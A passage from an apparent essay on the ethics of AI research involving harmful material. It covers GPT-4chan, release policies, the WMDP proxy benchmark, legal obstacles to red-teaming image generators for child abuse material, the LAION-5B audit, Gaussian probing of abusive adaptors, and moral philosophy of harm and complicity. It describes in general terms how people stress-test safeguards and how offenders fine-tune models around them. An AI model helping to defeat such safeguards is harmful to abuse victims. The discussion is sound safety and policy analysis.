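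The project's one interesting result was that GPT-4chan outperformed GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers. Because 4chan is an unreliable source, this may reveal a weakness in the test. But Kilcher could have run the test without letting the bots post. Their posts added abuse to a forum that already had a lot of it, and it's hard to see how they helped anyone trying to reduce it.

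### How much to release

Researchers who decide to publish can still limit how much they release and who can see it, but each limit makes it harder for some people to check the work or build on it.

| Option | What outsiders can check | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything | People harmed by any misuse |
| Access on request | Everything, if the authors agree | Students, critics and anyone the authors don't know |
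| Harmless proxy | Results on the proxy | People who need to know about the real danger |
| Withholding | Only what the paper describes | Nearly everyone except the reviewers |

Full release is best for replication, because anyone can look for mistakes, including people the researchers would never have chosen. It is also the only option that nobody can reverse, which is a reason to release less at first and more later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Grover's makers did with their weights. But until the rest is released, defenders can't use it to prepare. One of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 complained that OpenAI was taking several months, when software researchers often wait about one month.

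Access on request depends on the people who handle the requests. They have to check who is asking, and a student or an activist is harder to verify than a professor at a known university. They may also be slow to help someone who wants to prove them wrong. The authors then have to trust recipients not to pass the file on. An online service avoids this because users never get the file, but they also can't examine the weights, and their experiments may stop working when the owner changes the model.

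A harmless proxy for dangerous material lets everyone run the same test without getting the material itself. The best-known example is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the set of multiple-choice questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to test filtered models. It covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks but is meant to leave out the most dangerous details. Developers can use it to check whether removing hazardous text from training has worked.

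Publishing the WMDP questions has already improved how people use the benchmark. Because the biology questions are public, O'Brien and colleagues could correct for the fact that the longest answer is often the right one. If the questions had been secret, developers might still think a model knew biology when it was just picking the longest answers.

A proxy test doesn't directly measure whether a model can help someone cause harm. A model could know the related science but not the dangerous steps, or it could fail the multiple-choice questions and still help someone with a practical problem. Checking this requires testing the model on the dangerous material itself, which only a few trusted people can do. A proxy may also create a slight attention hazard by indicating which harmless subjects experts consider closest to the dangerous ones.

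Withholding harmful material protects best against people who couldn't have produced it themselves, but it forces readers to trust the authors. Giakoumoglou and colleagues, for example, withheld the harmful pictures they used to test moderation tools, so readers can't check whether the raters were right about the pictures the tools missed. O'Brien and colleagues compromised by releasing their filtered models but not the documents they had removed. Outsiders can attack the models to see whether the filtering holds, but they can't check whether it removed the right documents.

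The people closest to these decisions are not neutral. Bostrom thinks that scholars are likely to overrate the importance of their own field and suggests involving less biased outsiders. Kantrowitz's point about secrecy also applies to companies, since a developer who withholds a model for safety also keeps it from competitors. The review by Spiez Laboratory and the journal's reviewers is a reasonable example of outside judgment, although they saw the work only after the team had done it.

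### Tiered access to biological data

The choice between open and closed data is especially difficult in biology. Maiwald and colleagues suggested in 2026 that developers of protein models also control access to the models or the data, because retraining can undo the effects of data filtering with little compute.

Tiered access would sort data by how much damage someone could do with it. For example, a database could leave most sequences open to everyone, ask users to register for some of the rest, and reserve the most dangerous measurements for vetted researchers. These might include measurements from experiments showing which mutations help a virus spread. Vetted researchers could train models or run analyses on the database's own computers without downloading the data.

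Restricting access would work much better for new data than for old. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, and nobody can remove them from every computer that holds a copy. Restricting them now would mostly inconvenience honest researchers. Restrictions are more promising for data that nobody has published yet or that only a few laboratories can produce.

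Restrictions can also slow work that protects people. Brackmann and colleagues report that pharmaceutical companies began work on COVID-19 vaccines shortly after the genetic sequence of the virus appeared. Within 33 days of the sequence's publication, researchers in Switzerland were working with a reconstructed virus in their laboratory. It would be frightening if an attacker could work that fast, but during an outbreak, taking a month to approve each request could lead to deaths. Tiered access would therefore need a fast exception for emergencies.

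Virologists have practical knowledge of what should be restricted. *Virologist Opinions*, which reports interviews with virologists, warns that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk. One way to limit this damage is to restrict very little. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that evaluations should prioritise abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and should happen before a model is deployed. Applying the same priority to data would put only a small share of it in the most restricted tier. Even then, vetting would probably favour large institutions in rich countries, because they can more easily provide references and secure computers. A scientist in a poorer country may be closer to the next outbreak but have more trouble getting access.

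### Has anyone misused the published material?

Fortune reported that during the dispute over GPT-4chan, Kilcher asked a critic for a concrete example of harm the model had caused and complained that he got no answer. His own bots' posts are arguably an example, but there seems to be no other documented case of anyone using GPT-4chan, Grover or the drug-discovery team's method to hurt people.

A lack of known misuse is weak evidence that publishing a harmful model or dataset was safe. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that malicious users try to keep their behaviour secret, so known cases are a skewed sample. A hateful message usually doesn't reveal which model wrote it or which dataset that model was trained on. Nobody monitors a model once someone has downloaded it, though a company can monitor the users of its own chatbot.

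In an invented example, ten people who download a model misuse it, and investigators have a 5% chance of tracing each of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that investigators trace none of the ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The public record would then more likely than not show no misuse.

The lack of cases isn't evidence of hidden misuse either, and experts sometimes overestimate a technology's dangers. Brackmann and colleagues recall early worries that 3D printing would help people make equipment for chemical and biological weapons. So far, its capabilities haven't developed as people feared.

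Researchers can learn more by testing for risks before misuse happens. Goldstein and Sastry propose asking whether a system could serve a harmful purpose, then how well it does so, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. The toxic-molecule experiment mainly addressed the first question. To address the second, a team could give one group of testers a dataset or model it planned to release, give another group only what they could find online, and compare how well each group did on a harmless version of the attack. If the two groups did equally well, releasing the material would probably add little danger. This test can't show how many people want to carry out an attack, but the team can run it before publication, while it can still withhold the material.

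## Sexual abuse imagery, where generating a test case can be a crime

Developers usually test a model for a harmful ability by asking it for the forbidden output and checking what it produces. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the test may itself be a crime. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, point out that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, trying to generate CSAM is unlawful whatever the reason, even if the attempt fails. Red teaming for most other kinds of harmful content doesn't have this problem.

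*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists who is allowed to do what, mainly from a US perspective. A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image that lets software recognise a known picture without anyone looking at it.

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
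| Train a model on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children receive reports of abuse images and can hold the images, but they can't test whether a model will make new ones. Police can, but Kale and colleagues say police may lack the budget or technical expertise. Almost nobody has both the permission and the means to test an image generator in the usual way.

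Leaving models untested also harms people. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that it found 13 the year before. The hotline also found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

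### Grok and the fear of prosecution

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and girls into sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is much broader than "illegal", and many of the pictures showed people in swimwear.

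Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, argues that legal risk deters companies from looking for such failures. A company that tests its model thoroughly may commit a serious crime, while one that doesn't test may learn only from the public that its safeguards don't work. She therefore wants a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability for specified work done in good faith. Kale and colleagues provide some support for her account, reporting that developers either test for harmless stand-ins or avoid such testing entirely. The UK Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) also says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented.

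But Grok is a poor example of the law preventing a test, because xAI could have found most of the problem legally. An employee could have uploaded a photograph of an adult who had agreed to the test and asked Grok to undress them, which laws against CSAM don't forbid. Once complaints were public, xAI knew about the problem without a test, and a safe harbour couldn't have made it fix the problem. It first limited the feature to paying users, and only in mid-January said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes.

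Pfefferkorn's argument is stronger for companies that do want to test. A test with adults can show whether a model will undress someone in a photograph, but not whether a safeguard specifically to protect children works. For example, a generator might allow adult nudity and rely on a classifier to estimate the age of the person in each picture. Someone would have to try to get illegal pictures past the classifier to find out how often it fails.

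### The UK's unfinished testing defence

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers permit such tests. Under section 111, they can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences such as making indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Testers could investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool, such as a suspicious model found online, to create prohibited material. They could also test whether a tool, such as an ordinary image generator awaiting release, can create such material.

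The Act protects testers only after ministers write the regulations, get Parliament to approve them, and authorise each tester. The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers don't seem to have used it. Until they do, a company that generated an illegal image as a test couldn't rely on section 111.

The regulations could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and fine testers who break the conditions. The *Delegated powers memorandum* explains that ministers want to be able to change the rules as the technology changes. Parliament would vote on the regulations but not on individual authorisations. This is a reasonable way to handle technical details, but it leaves open who will qualify, which is the most important question. High fees or strict security requirements could limit testing to large companies and government bodies, and exclude university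 researchers who might report results that a company would prefer to keep private. The defence also permits testing without requiring it, so it wouldn't have forced xAI to do any.

A separate part of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. It has its own defence for people who prove they acted to prevent or investigate crime, but the defence covers only the tool, so someone who used the tool to make an image would need another defence for the image.

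The Act treats tools for making fake intimate images differently. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply one, but developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the subject's consent. This gives developers a reason to test their safeguards, because a company that has never tried to break them will find it harder to show that it took all reasonable steps.

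### The EU and the United States

A new prohibition in the EU's AI Act applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems for generating CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. A limited defence, which can cover authorised testing, depends on whether someone acts "without right". EU law has used this phrase for child abuse images since a 2011 directive, which explains that member states may allow conduct for medical, scientific or similar purposes, as well as the work of public authorities under national law. A company therefore can't assume that good intentions are enough. It needs to know what each country where it tests has authorised, since this may differ.

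The United States has no federal safe harbour for testing. Some states, including Arkansas, have made exceptions in their own laws, but these don't bind federal prosecutors, so a national company that tested in Arkansas would still risk federal prosecution.

Proposals for a federal rule differ in whom they would protect. A broad defence for good-faith testing would help small companies and independent researchers, but an offender could also claim to be a tester. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to create secure ways for vetted institutions to test models. That would make false claims harder, but most developers would have to wait for someone else to test their models. An untested model can reach millions of people within days, so the vetted institutions would need enough staff to keep up with releases.

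A ruling of August 2026 offers testers very little legal protection. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images of children in sexually explicit positions, and with sending such images to a minor. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, holding that the law was unconstitutional as applied to his possession of obscene AI-generated images at home. The court considered itself bound by two Supreme Court precedents, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which limits bans on sexual images made without real children.

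The decision was unanimous. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* notes that it concerns images that don't depict a particular child. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one judge accepted that precedent required the result but thought new guidance from the Supreme Court would help courts, given how far technology has advanced.

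The ruling leaves the other charges in place, so it is still a crime to produce such images, distribute them or send them to a minor. It also doesn't protect people who possess abuse images of real children. Nor does it protect a tester who asks a model for CSAM, because the tester is trying to produce it and a company's server is not a private home. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

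### Finding abuse images in LAION-5B

Auditing training data is legally easier than testing a finished model, because software can search for known images without making new ones. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed this by auditing LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular open image generators.

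Thiel first narrowed the search to links that LAION's own classifier had rated as very likely to be unsafe. He then used hash matching to compare the pictures with abuse images that authorities had already identified. The matching tolerates small changes such as resizing. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies with legal authority to examine the material, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed about 1,000 of them.

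The true number was probably higher. Hash matching misses abuse images that no hotline has seen, many of the links no longer worked, and Thiel searched only the part of the collection that a classifier had picked out. The audit led LAION to withdraw the collection. In 2024 it released a cleaned version, after matching the collection against lists from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links. Refusing to investigate LAION-5B because of what it might contain would have left those links in use.

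The audit couldn't change models that had already trained on the data, or show that a model trained on a clean collection would be safe. Even 3,226 entries are less than one in a million of LAION-5B, and Friedrich and colleagues had already found that generators can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. Kale and colleagues showed this with a harmless stand-in. They trained generators on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses, and the generators could still draw the combination. A generator that has learned to draw children and adult nudity may likewise be able to combine them.

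Removing either pictures of children or adult content from the training data would help only if developers removed nearly all of it. Kale and colleagues cite an experiment by Cretu and colleagues (2025), who used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data. The generator could still draw children wearing glasses. Removing more pictures of children would make the generator worse at drawing children for schoolbooks or medical leaflets, so filtering adult content is probably less damaging.

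Filters can't catch everything, and nobody knows how much of the dangerous material must be removed, or whether removing 99.9% would be enough. Experiments with glasses can show how models combine concepts in general, but glasses are small, common and visually simple, so the threshold for nudity could be quite different. Researchers can't lawfully run the direct experiment, which would be to train generators on data with different amounts of CSAM removed and count their illegal outputs.

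### Testing a model without making an image

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include staff of the child-protection non-profit Thorn, tried to detect a dangerous model from its internal activity. They studied adaptors, small files that change how an image generator behaves. A user can train an adaptor on a few hundred pictures to make a generator draw in a certain style, then share it for anyone with the same base model to load. Offenders use the same technique to specialise models in child abuse images.

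Websites that host adaptors have to decide which ones to allow. They can't lawfully check for CSAM by generating pictures, and even for legal content there are too many adaptors for people to test them all. An earlier method didn't generate pictures, but it needed example images of whatever the adaptor was meant to draw, and using those is also unlawful when they are CSAM.

An image generator of this type starts with random numbers, called noise, and removes the noise over many steps until the numbers describe a picture. A final stage turns those numbers into an image that a person can see. The researchers' method, Gaussian probing, uses the noise-removal steps but leaves out the final stage.

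1. The tester loads an adaptor into its base model and draws many sets of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. There is no prompt, so nobody asks for a child or for anything sexual.
2. The model processes each set for a fixed number of steps. At each step, software records the activations in chosen layers of the network.
3. The software averages the activations over all the steps and all the random inputs. If H is the activations, T the number of steps and m the number of inputs, the summary for an adaptor is (1/m) × Σⱼ (1/T) × Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(adaptor, inputⱼ).
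4. A simple classifier, trained on the summaries of adaptors whose type is already known, predicts whether a new adaptor is ordinary, specialised in adult sexual content or specialised in CSAM.

The random inputs don't need to resemble abuse images, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which alters its activations even when it processes noise. For a small change, the shift in activations is roughly the change in weights multiplied by how sensitive the activations are to each weight. Averaging over many inputs cancels much of the variation between noise samples and leaves a pattern that mostly reflects the adaptor. If adaptors trained on similar content shift the activations in similar ways, a classifier can learn to recognise them.

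Training a classifier directly on the numbers in the adaptor file would be simpler, but the classifier can end up relying on how much an adaptor changes the model's weights. Among about 1,000 adaptors from the hosting site CivitAI, those for adult sexual content tended to make larger changes because their makers had used different training settings. When the researchers rescaled the adaptors to remove this clue, the file-based classifier's AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUC with Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This matters in practice because an uploader could easily rescale an adaptor.

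It's less clear how the law would treat the intermediate numbers. British law on indecent photographs of children includes stored data that someone could convert into a photograph. Gaussian probing keeps only averages, which nobody could turn back into a picture, but the model briefly holds numbers that its final stage could decode into one. The legal risk is probably much lower than with an ordinary test, because there is no prompt and no attempt to get a particular image. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against searching for the most informative inputs, because the search might find inputs that would produce CSAM and could count as intent to generate it.

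### What the 100% figure means

The researchers tested Gaussian probing on 126 CSAM-specialised adaptors for three generators, along with about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI. It identified every CSAM-specialised adaptor.

| Base model | CSAM-specialised adaptors | Identified | Random inputs per adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 512 |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 512 |
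| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4 |

This is a recall of 100%, meaning that the method missed none of the harmful adaptors. Its overall accuracy was lower because it also flagged some adaptors not labelled as harmful. For FLUX.1-dev, it classified 4.21% of the ordinary adaptors and 1.90% of the adult ones as CSAM-specialised. For the two older generators, it flagged under 1% of the ordinary ones. Some of the flagged adult adaptors may have been trained on abuse images that nobody had noticed, in which case the method classified them correctly.

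The samples are also small. A method that catches only 85% of such adaptors would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty, and one that catches about 96% would catch 74 out of 74 about as often. Both calculations assume that the adaptors are independent, and they may not be. If one offender made several of them, similar adaptors could appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the task easier. Readers can't check for this because Suriyakumar and colleagues sensibly withheld where the adaptors came from, so that nobody could use the paper to find them. The researchers say that their results don't show near-perfect detection in real use.

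False alarms would be a serious burden on a large site. Suppose people upload 100,000 adaptors in a month and 100 of them are specialised in CSAM. A method that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 1,099 flags, about 9% of them correct. If it wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, it would produce 4,096 flags, about 2% of them correct. The site could decline to host everything flagged, which would annoy thousands of innocent users but wouldn't accuse them of a crime. It shouldn't report users to the police on this evidence alone, and it couldn't generate pictures to check which flags were correct.

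Gaussian probing is also limited to detecting adaptors trained directly on a certain kind of content. It wasn't designed to detect two adaptors that are harmless separately but dangerous together, or to judge whether a base model could already make CSAM. Offenders may find better disguises than rescaling. The researchers ask anyone who discovers one to tell them privately first, so that sites using the method can fix the weakness before it becomes public.

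### Who still has to hold the harmful models?

Someone has to possess CSAM-specialised adaptors to train and check the classifier. Authorised bodies kept them throughout, and Suriyakumar and colleagues, who never held any, arranged the tests under legal and organisational safeguards. These restrictions were part of the reason they used only four random inputs for FLUX.1-dev.

Each base model has different layers and activations, so a classifier trained for one generator won't simply work on the next. Authorised bodies will need new examples of harmful adaptors whenever offenders move to a new model, and they will have to establish what each adaptor is for. They might rely on how an offender advertised it or on evidence from a police investigation. Otherwise, somebody with the legal power to generate CSAM would have to use the adaptor, which the method was meant to avoid.

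Gaussian probing therefore reduces engagement with harmful content without eliminating it. A few secure institutions would hold dangerous models so that thousands of moderators and developers wouldn't have to generate or view the images. This seems a good trade, especially since viewing such material can traumatise people. But those institutions would need very strong security, because a leak would release working tools for abuse.

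To develop the method legally, the team trained 1,000 adaptors on adult pornography from public datasets, after using Thorn's detection software to remove suspected CSAM. They acknowledge that the data may still have included intimate images of adults who never consented. They planned to delete the adult datasets and adaptors when the paper was published. It is a separate moral question whether making or using such images wrongs the people in them even if nobody sees the result.

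### Tests and real offending

Safety tests can miss how offenders use models. Testers typically type requests into the model as its developer released it. According to the government's factsheet, offenders fine-tune ordinary models on large collections of abuse images or on the likeness of a specific child, sell the results to one another and share written guides. A model could therefore refuse every test prompt and still become dangerous after a few hours of fine-tuning. Demeocq and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh interviewed UK police about this gap.

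Offenders can also start from existing images. Kale and colleagues describe people who sexualise ordinary photographs of children for blackmail, and others who partly edit real abuse images, which makes it hard for police to tell whether a child is being abused now, has already been rescued or has been added by software. In a survey they cite, 13% of victims of sexual extortion in the United States said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. Testing only whether a generator produces CSAM from a written description would miss this kind of editing. A better test of an editing tool would start from a photograph, and developers can do much of that work lawfully with photographs of consenting adults.

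Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems, several of which come from the same lack of access. One is building models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Existing methods usually require developers to train on the task they want to block, which here would mean training on CSAM. Researchers might instead build a model that becomes useless if someone fine-tunes it on depictions of children together with adult sexual content, but not on either alone. They have barely explored this approach. Another problem is detecting harmful prompts and pictures when developers have few real examples and offenders keep changing their methods.

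Kale and colleagues recommend that developers work with hotlines and police, who can give them limited, secure access to what they need. They also want developers to ask survivors about imperfect data cleaning, since any abuse images a filter misses would still be used in training. Police could describe the methods they see in investigations so developers know which abilities to test. Those descriptions would need the same care as the adaptors, because a detailed account of how offenders get around safeguards would teach others to do it.

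## Whether causing less harm overall is enough to justify the work

An institution that stores abuse models so that nobody else has to generate a test image accepts a small harm to prevent a larger one. Most defences of engagement with harmful content have this form, and we can write the comparison as a rule. Engaging is better than doing nothing when

cB > H + pL.

B is the harm that a successful defence would prevent, and c is the chance that this work produces the defence and nothing else would. H is the harm of doing the work, such as distress among labellers. p is the chance that the work leads to misuse, and L is the damage that misuse would do.

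The table works through two invented cases. In one, a team generates hateful sentences to train a detector. In the other, a team writes realistic weapons instructions to test a safety classifier, first without and then with strict controls on who can see them.

| Invented case | B | c | H | p | L | Expected benefit (cB) | Expected cost (H + pL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 100 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
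| Weapons test, no controls | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,001 |
| Weapons test, access controls | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 100 | 51 |

The detector work is worth doing because a stolen collection of insults does limited damage, even though misuse is ten times as likely as in the weapons test without access controls. The weapons test could prevent far more harm, but without access controls, its 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe outweighs that benefit. Access controls lower the chance to 1 in 2,000, and the benefit then outweighs the risk.

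The break-even point for the weapons test is a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small from the record of past misuse, so the verdict depends on a guess. Controls can also lower the benefit. If they kept out enough defenders to halve c, the expected benefit would be 50, and the expected harm would again slightly exceed it.

A team usually has options besides generating harmful content and doing nothing. Suppose a harmless substitute would give the detector team 80% of the benefit, or 24 of the 30 units. Generating hateful sentences as well would add only 6 units of benefit and cause 10 units of harm, so the team should use the substitute alone. Generation would be worth adding only if the substitute gave less than two-thirds of the benefit. Gaussian probing is one real substitute, since it can identify many dangerous image models without generating an image.

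People who reject weighing harms against benefits also have a reason to look for harmless substitutes. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in Catholic ethics, allows some harmful side effects of a good act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that people who regret causing a harm can be expected to avoid it or keep it small. A team that never looked for a harmless method would fail that test even if its work reduced harm overall.

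Estimates of H also depend on who makes them. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. They also report that several scholars think the people who suffer a harm are best placed to define it. A team with no members from the groups it studies could easily underestimate H.

### Doing harm and allowing it

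The rule gives equal weight to harm a developer causes and equally large harm the developer fails to prevent. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the main positions. In 1975, James Rachels described a case in which a man named Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In a second case, Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones's behaviour was just as bad as Smith's, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

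Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can still be equally bad. He argued that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it because people's bodies belong to them. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why people should have rights against harm that take priority over rights to help, rather than some other set of rights. Fiona Woollard answers that owning anything, including a body, requires protection from other people's intrusions and some freedom to refuse their demands.

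If Quinn and Woollard are right, the harm that a project does should count for more than the harm it prevents. The detector project is expected to prevent three times as much harm as it does, so it would still pass unless harm done counted more than three times as heavily. Quinn doesn't give such a number in his argument, but he does give weight to whether the people affected agree, which the rule leaves out.

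Misuse by strangers is harder to classify as either doing or allowing harm. Someone who publishes a tool for removing a model's refusals hurts nobody directly, but removes a barrier that was stopping others. Philippa Foot counted removing a barrier as allowing harm, while Quinn counted it as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put it in between, arguing that people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. That seems about right for publishing, because somebody else decides to cause the damage but the publisher has made it easier to do.

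The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it doesn't always favour avoidance, because avoiding content can itself be an act. If a developer runs a filter that deletes a minority's writing and the model then works worse for that group, the developer can't say it merely failed to prevent that harm.

### Complicity in misuse

The person who uses a published dataset to harass people is the main wrongdoer, but whoever published it may be an accomplice. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that main wrongdoers and accomplices both contribute causally to the wrong, and that accomplices do so through what someone else does. On this view, working on an unpleasant subject is not enough to make someone complicit. A researcher who generates hateful sentences, trains a detector on them and then deletes them has not contributed to anyone's harassment campaign.

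If attackers could get the same material elsewhere, p is lower, possibly zero. But the team that published it may still be complicit. Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death when his colleague Hans would otherwise have done the same. Franz still killed the man, and having a replacement doesn't reduce his guilt. Franz did the torturing himself, though, while a publisher only supplies material, so the example doesn't settle the publisher's case. Katz extends the point to people who contribute to a company's wrongdoing by buying its products, and argues that someone can contribute causally, and so be complicit, without making a difference. By that reasoning, if a harasser uses a team's copy of a dataset, the team shares some responsibility even if nine other copies were online.

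Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that contributing to someone else's wrongdoing can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. A research team in that position still has a reason to limit its contribution, for example by publishing its findings but withholding the working examples.

### Consent and being used as a means

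Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity forbids using people merely as a means. *Never Merely as a Means* points out that it doesn't forbid using them as a means, which every employer does. A labeller who knows what the job involves, can refuse it, and gets fair pay and support is probably not being used merely as a means. That is much less clear if a recruiter leaves out what the texts contain, or if the worker can't afford to quit. Kant would not have accepted a worker's agreement as a complete answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, he thought that people can treat even themselves merely as means, although it is hard to see how his examples show this.

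The people in abusive images have usually not consented to the abuse or to any use of the images. Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans is especially hard to justify, because it presumes that they are available for one's purposes. A developer who collects pictures of abuse to train a detector involves the victims deliberately, because the pictures are useful only for what they show, whereas a developer who collects one accidentally while scraping the web does not. But Quinn's principle applies only if the involvement harms the victims.

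It is harder to say whether using a picture harms or wrongs the person in it when nobody sees the picture or learns of its use. If harm requires some effect on that person's life, H is zero. *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) describes a different account by C. V. A. Quinn (not the Quinn of the previous paragraph), who proposes that dignity depends on control over one's own life. Victims of unethical research, or their relatives, should therefore control the data taken from them. On this account, training a model on someone's intimate picture without asking wrongs that person even if the picture never leaves the server. The account also suggests asking survivors, or people they trust to represent them, how their pictures may be used. Some may want their pictures used to find and remove copies, but not to train an image generator.

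The need for consent can also be a reason to generate text rather than collect it. A generated insult aimed at an invented person exposes nobody, while a real post may identify both its writer and its target. The generated insult can still demean a real group, which cannot consent in the way a single person can. Consulting some of its members would be a reasonable precaution, but their approval would not amount to everyone's.

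### Who bears the burden

A total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. In the detector case, an H of 5 could mean a few unpleasant afternoons for each of fifty researchers or a mental breakdown for one contractor. Either way, the benefit goes to millions of people who never read the material.

In 2008, Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a test that applies to this question. In the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a track where it will kill one. Thomson argued that a bystander who wouldn't turn the trolley onto himself isn't entitled to turn it onto a stranger, just as nobody may steal a wallet to give the money to charity. Fitzpatrick replied in 2009 that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but there is still a strong reason to save the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both arguments.

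Thomson's test, applied to labelling, is whether the people who design a project would do a share of the reading themselves, at the same pace and with the same support. If they would refuse, they have probably underestimated H. Fitzpatrick's reply is weaker here than in the trolley case, because labelling isn't an emergency with only two options. A developer has time to share out the shifts, pay more, or have software do most of the labelling, and the injuries moderators and labellers have reported are a reason to do so. If a project causes less harm overall only because the burden falls on people with few other jobs to choose from, it needs a better plan.

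### Using tainted material that already exists

Some useful material exists only because somebody did something terrible, and refusing to use it won't undo the wrong. The debate about Nazi medical experiments concerns the narrower question of whether to use such material once it exists. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, recalls that Robert Pozos, a physiologist who studied hypothermia, asked him in 1988 about using results from the Dachau concentration camp. Nazi scientists there had kept prisoners in tanks of icy water or left them naked in freezing weather. They used 300 to 400 people and killed about 80. Pozos couldn't ethically obtain comparable results, because his own studies used people who had consented and came nowhere near lethal temperatures. Other researchers had already cited the Dachau results in papers from the 1950s to the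 1980s, according to Gillam.

The case for using the results of unethical research is that the harm is already done and the knowledge might save lives. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that a causal link to past wrongdoing doesn't make present research unethical, and that using such results is required when the benefit is large enough. Farahani and Janhonen also set out arguments on the other side. Using the data may seem to endorse how the experimenters got it, and it could teach future scientists that they can profit from atrocities. It also treats the victims as a resource that can still be used, and nobody asked for their consent.

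These arguments matter only if the data is useful. *Nazi Science* (Berger, 1990) reviewed the Dachau hypothermia experiments and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. Other critics doubt that measurements taken on sick and starving prisoners apply well to other people. If these critics are right, the benefit is close to zero and does little to justify using the data. AI developers could likewise ask whether abusive material is useful before debating whether a good purpose excuses keeping it.

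Caplan would allow the use of such information if there is no other way to save a life, prevent a disability or prevent intense suffering. He rejects national security as a justification, and he wants anyone who uses the information to explain where it came from, so that it doesn't come to be treated as ordinary medical knowledge. Farahani and Janhonen propose an international board, with representatives of the victims, to approve each use. They would require a minimum expected health benefit, mark every citation as unethical research and leave out the experimenters' names. Pozos eventually chose not to use the data himself, though he thought it should stay available to scientists.

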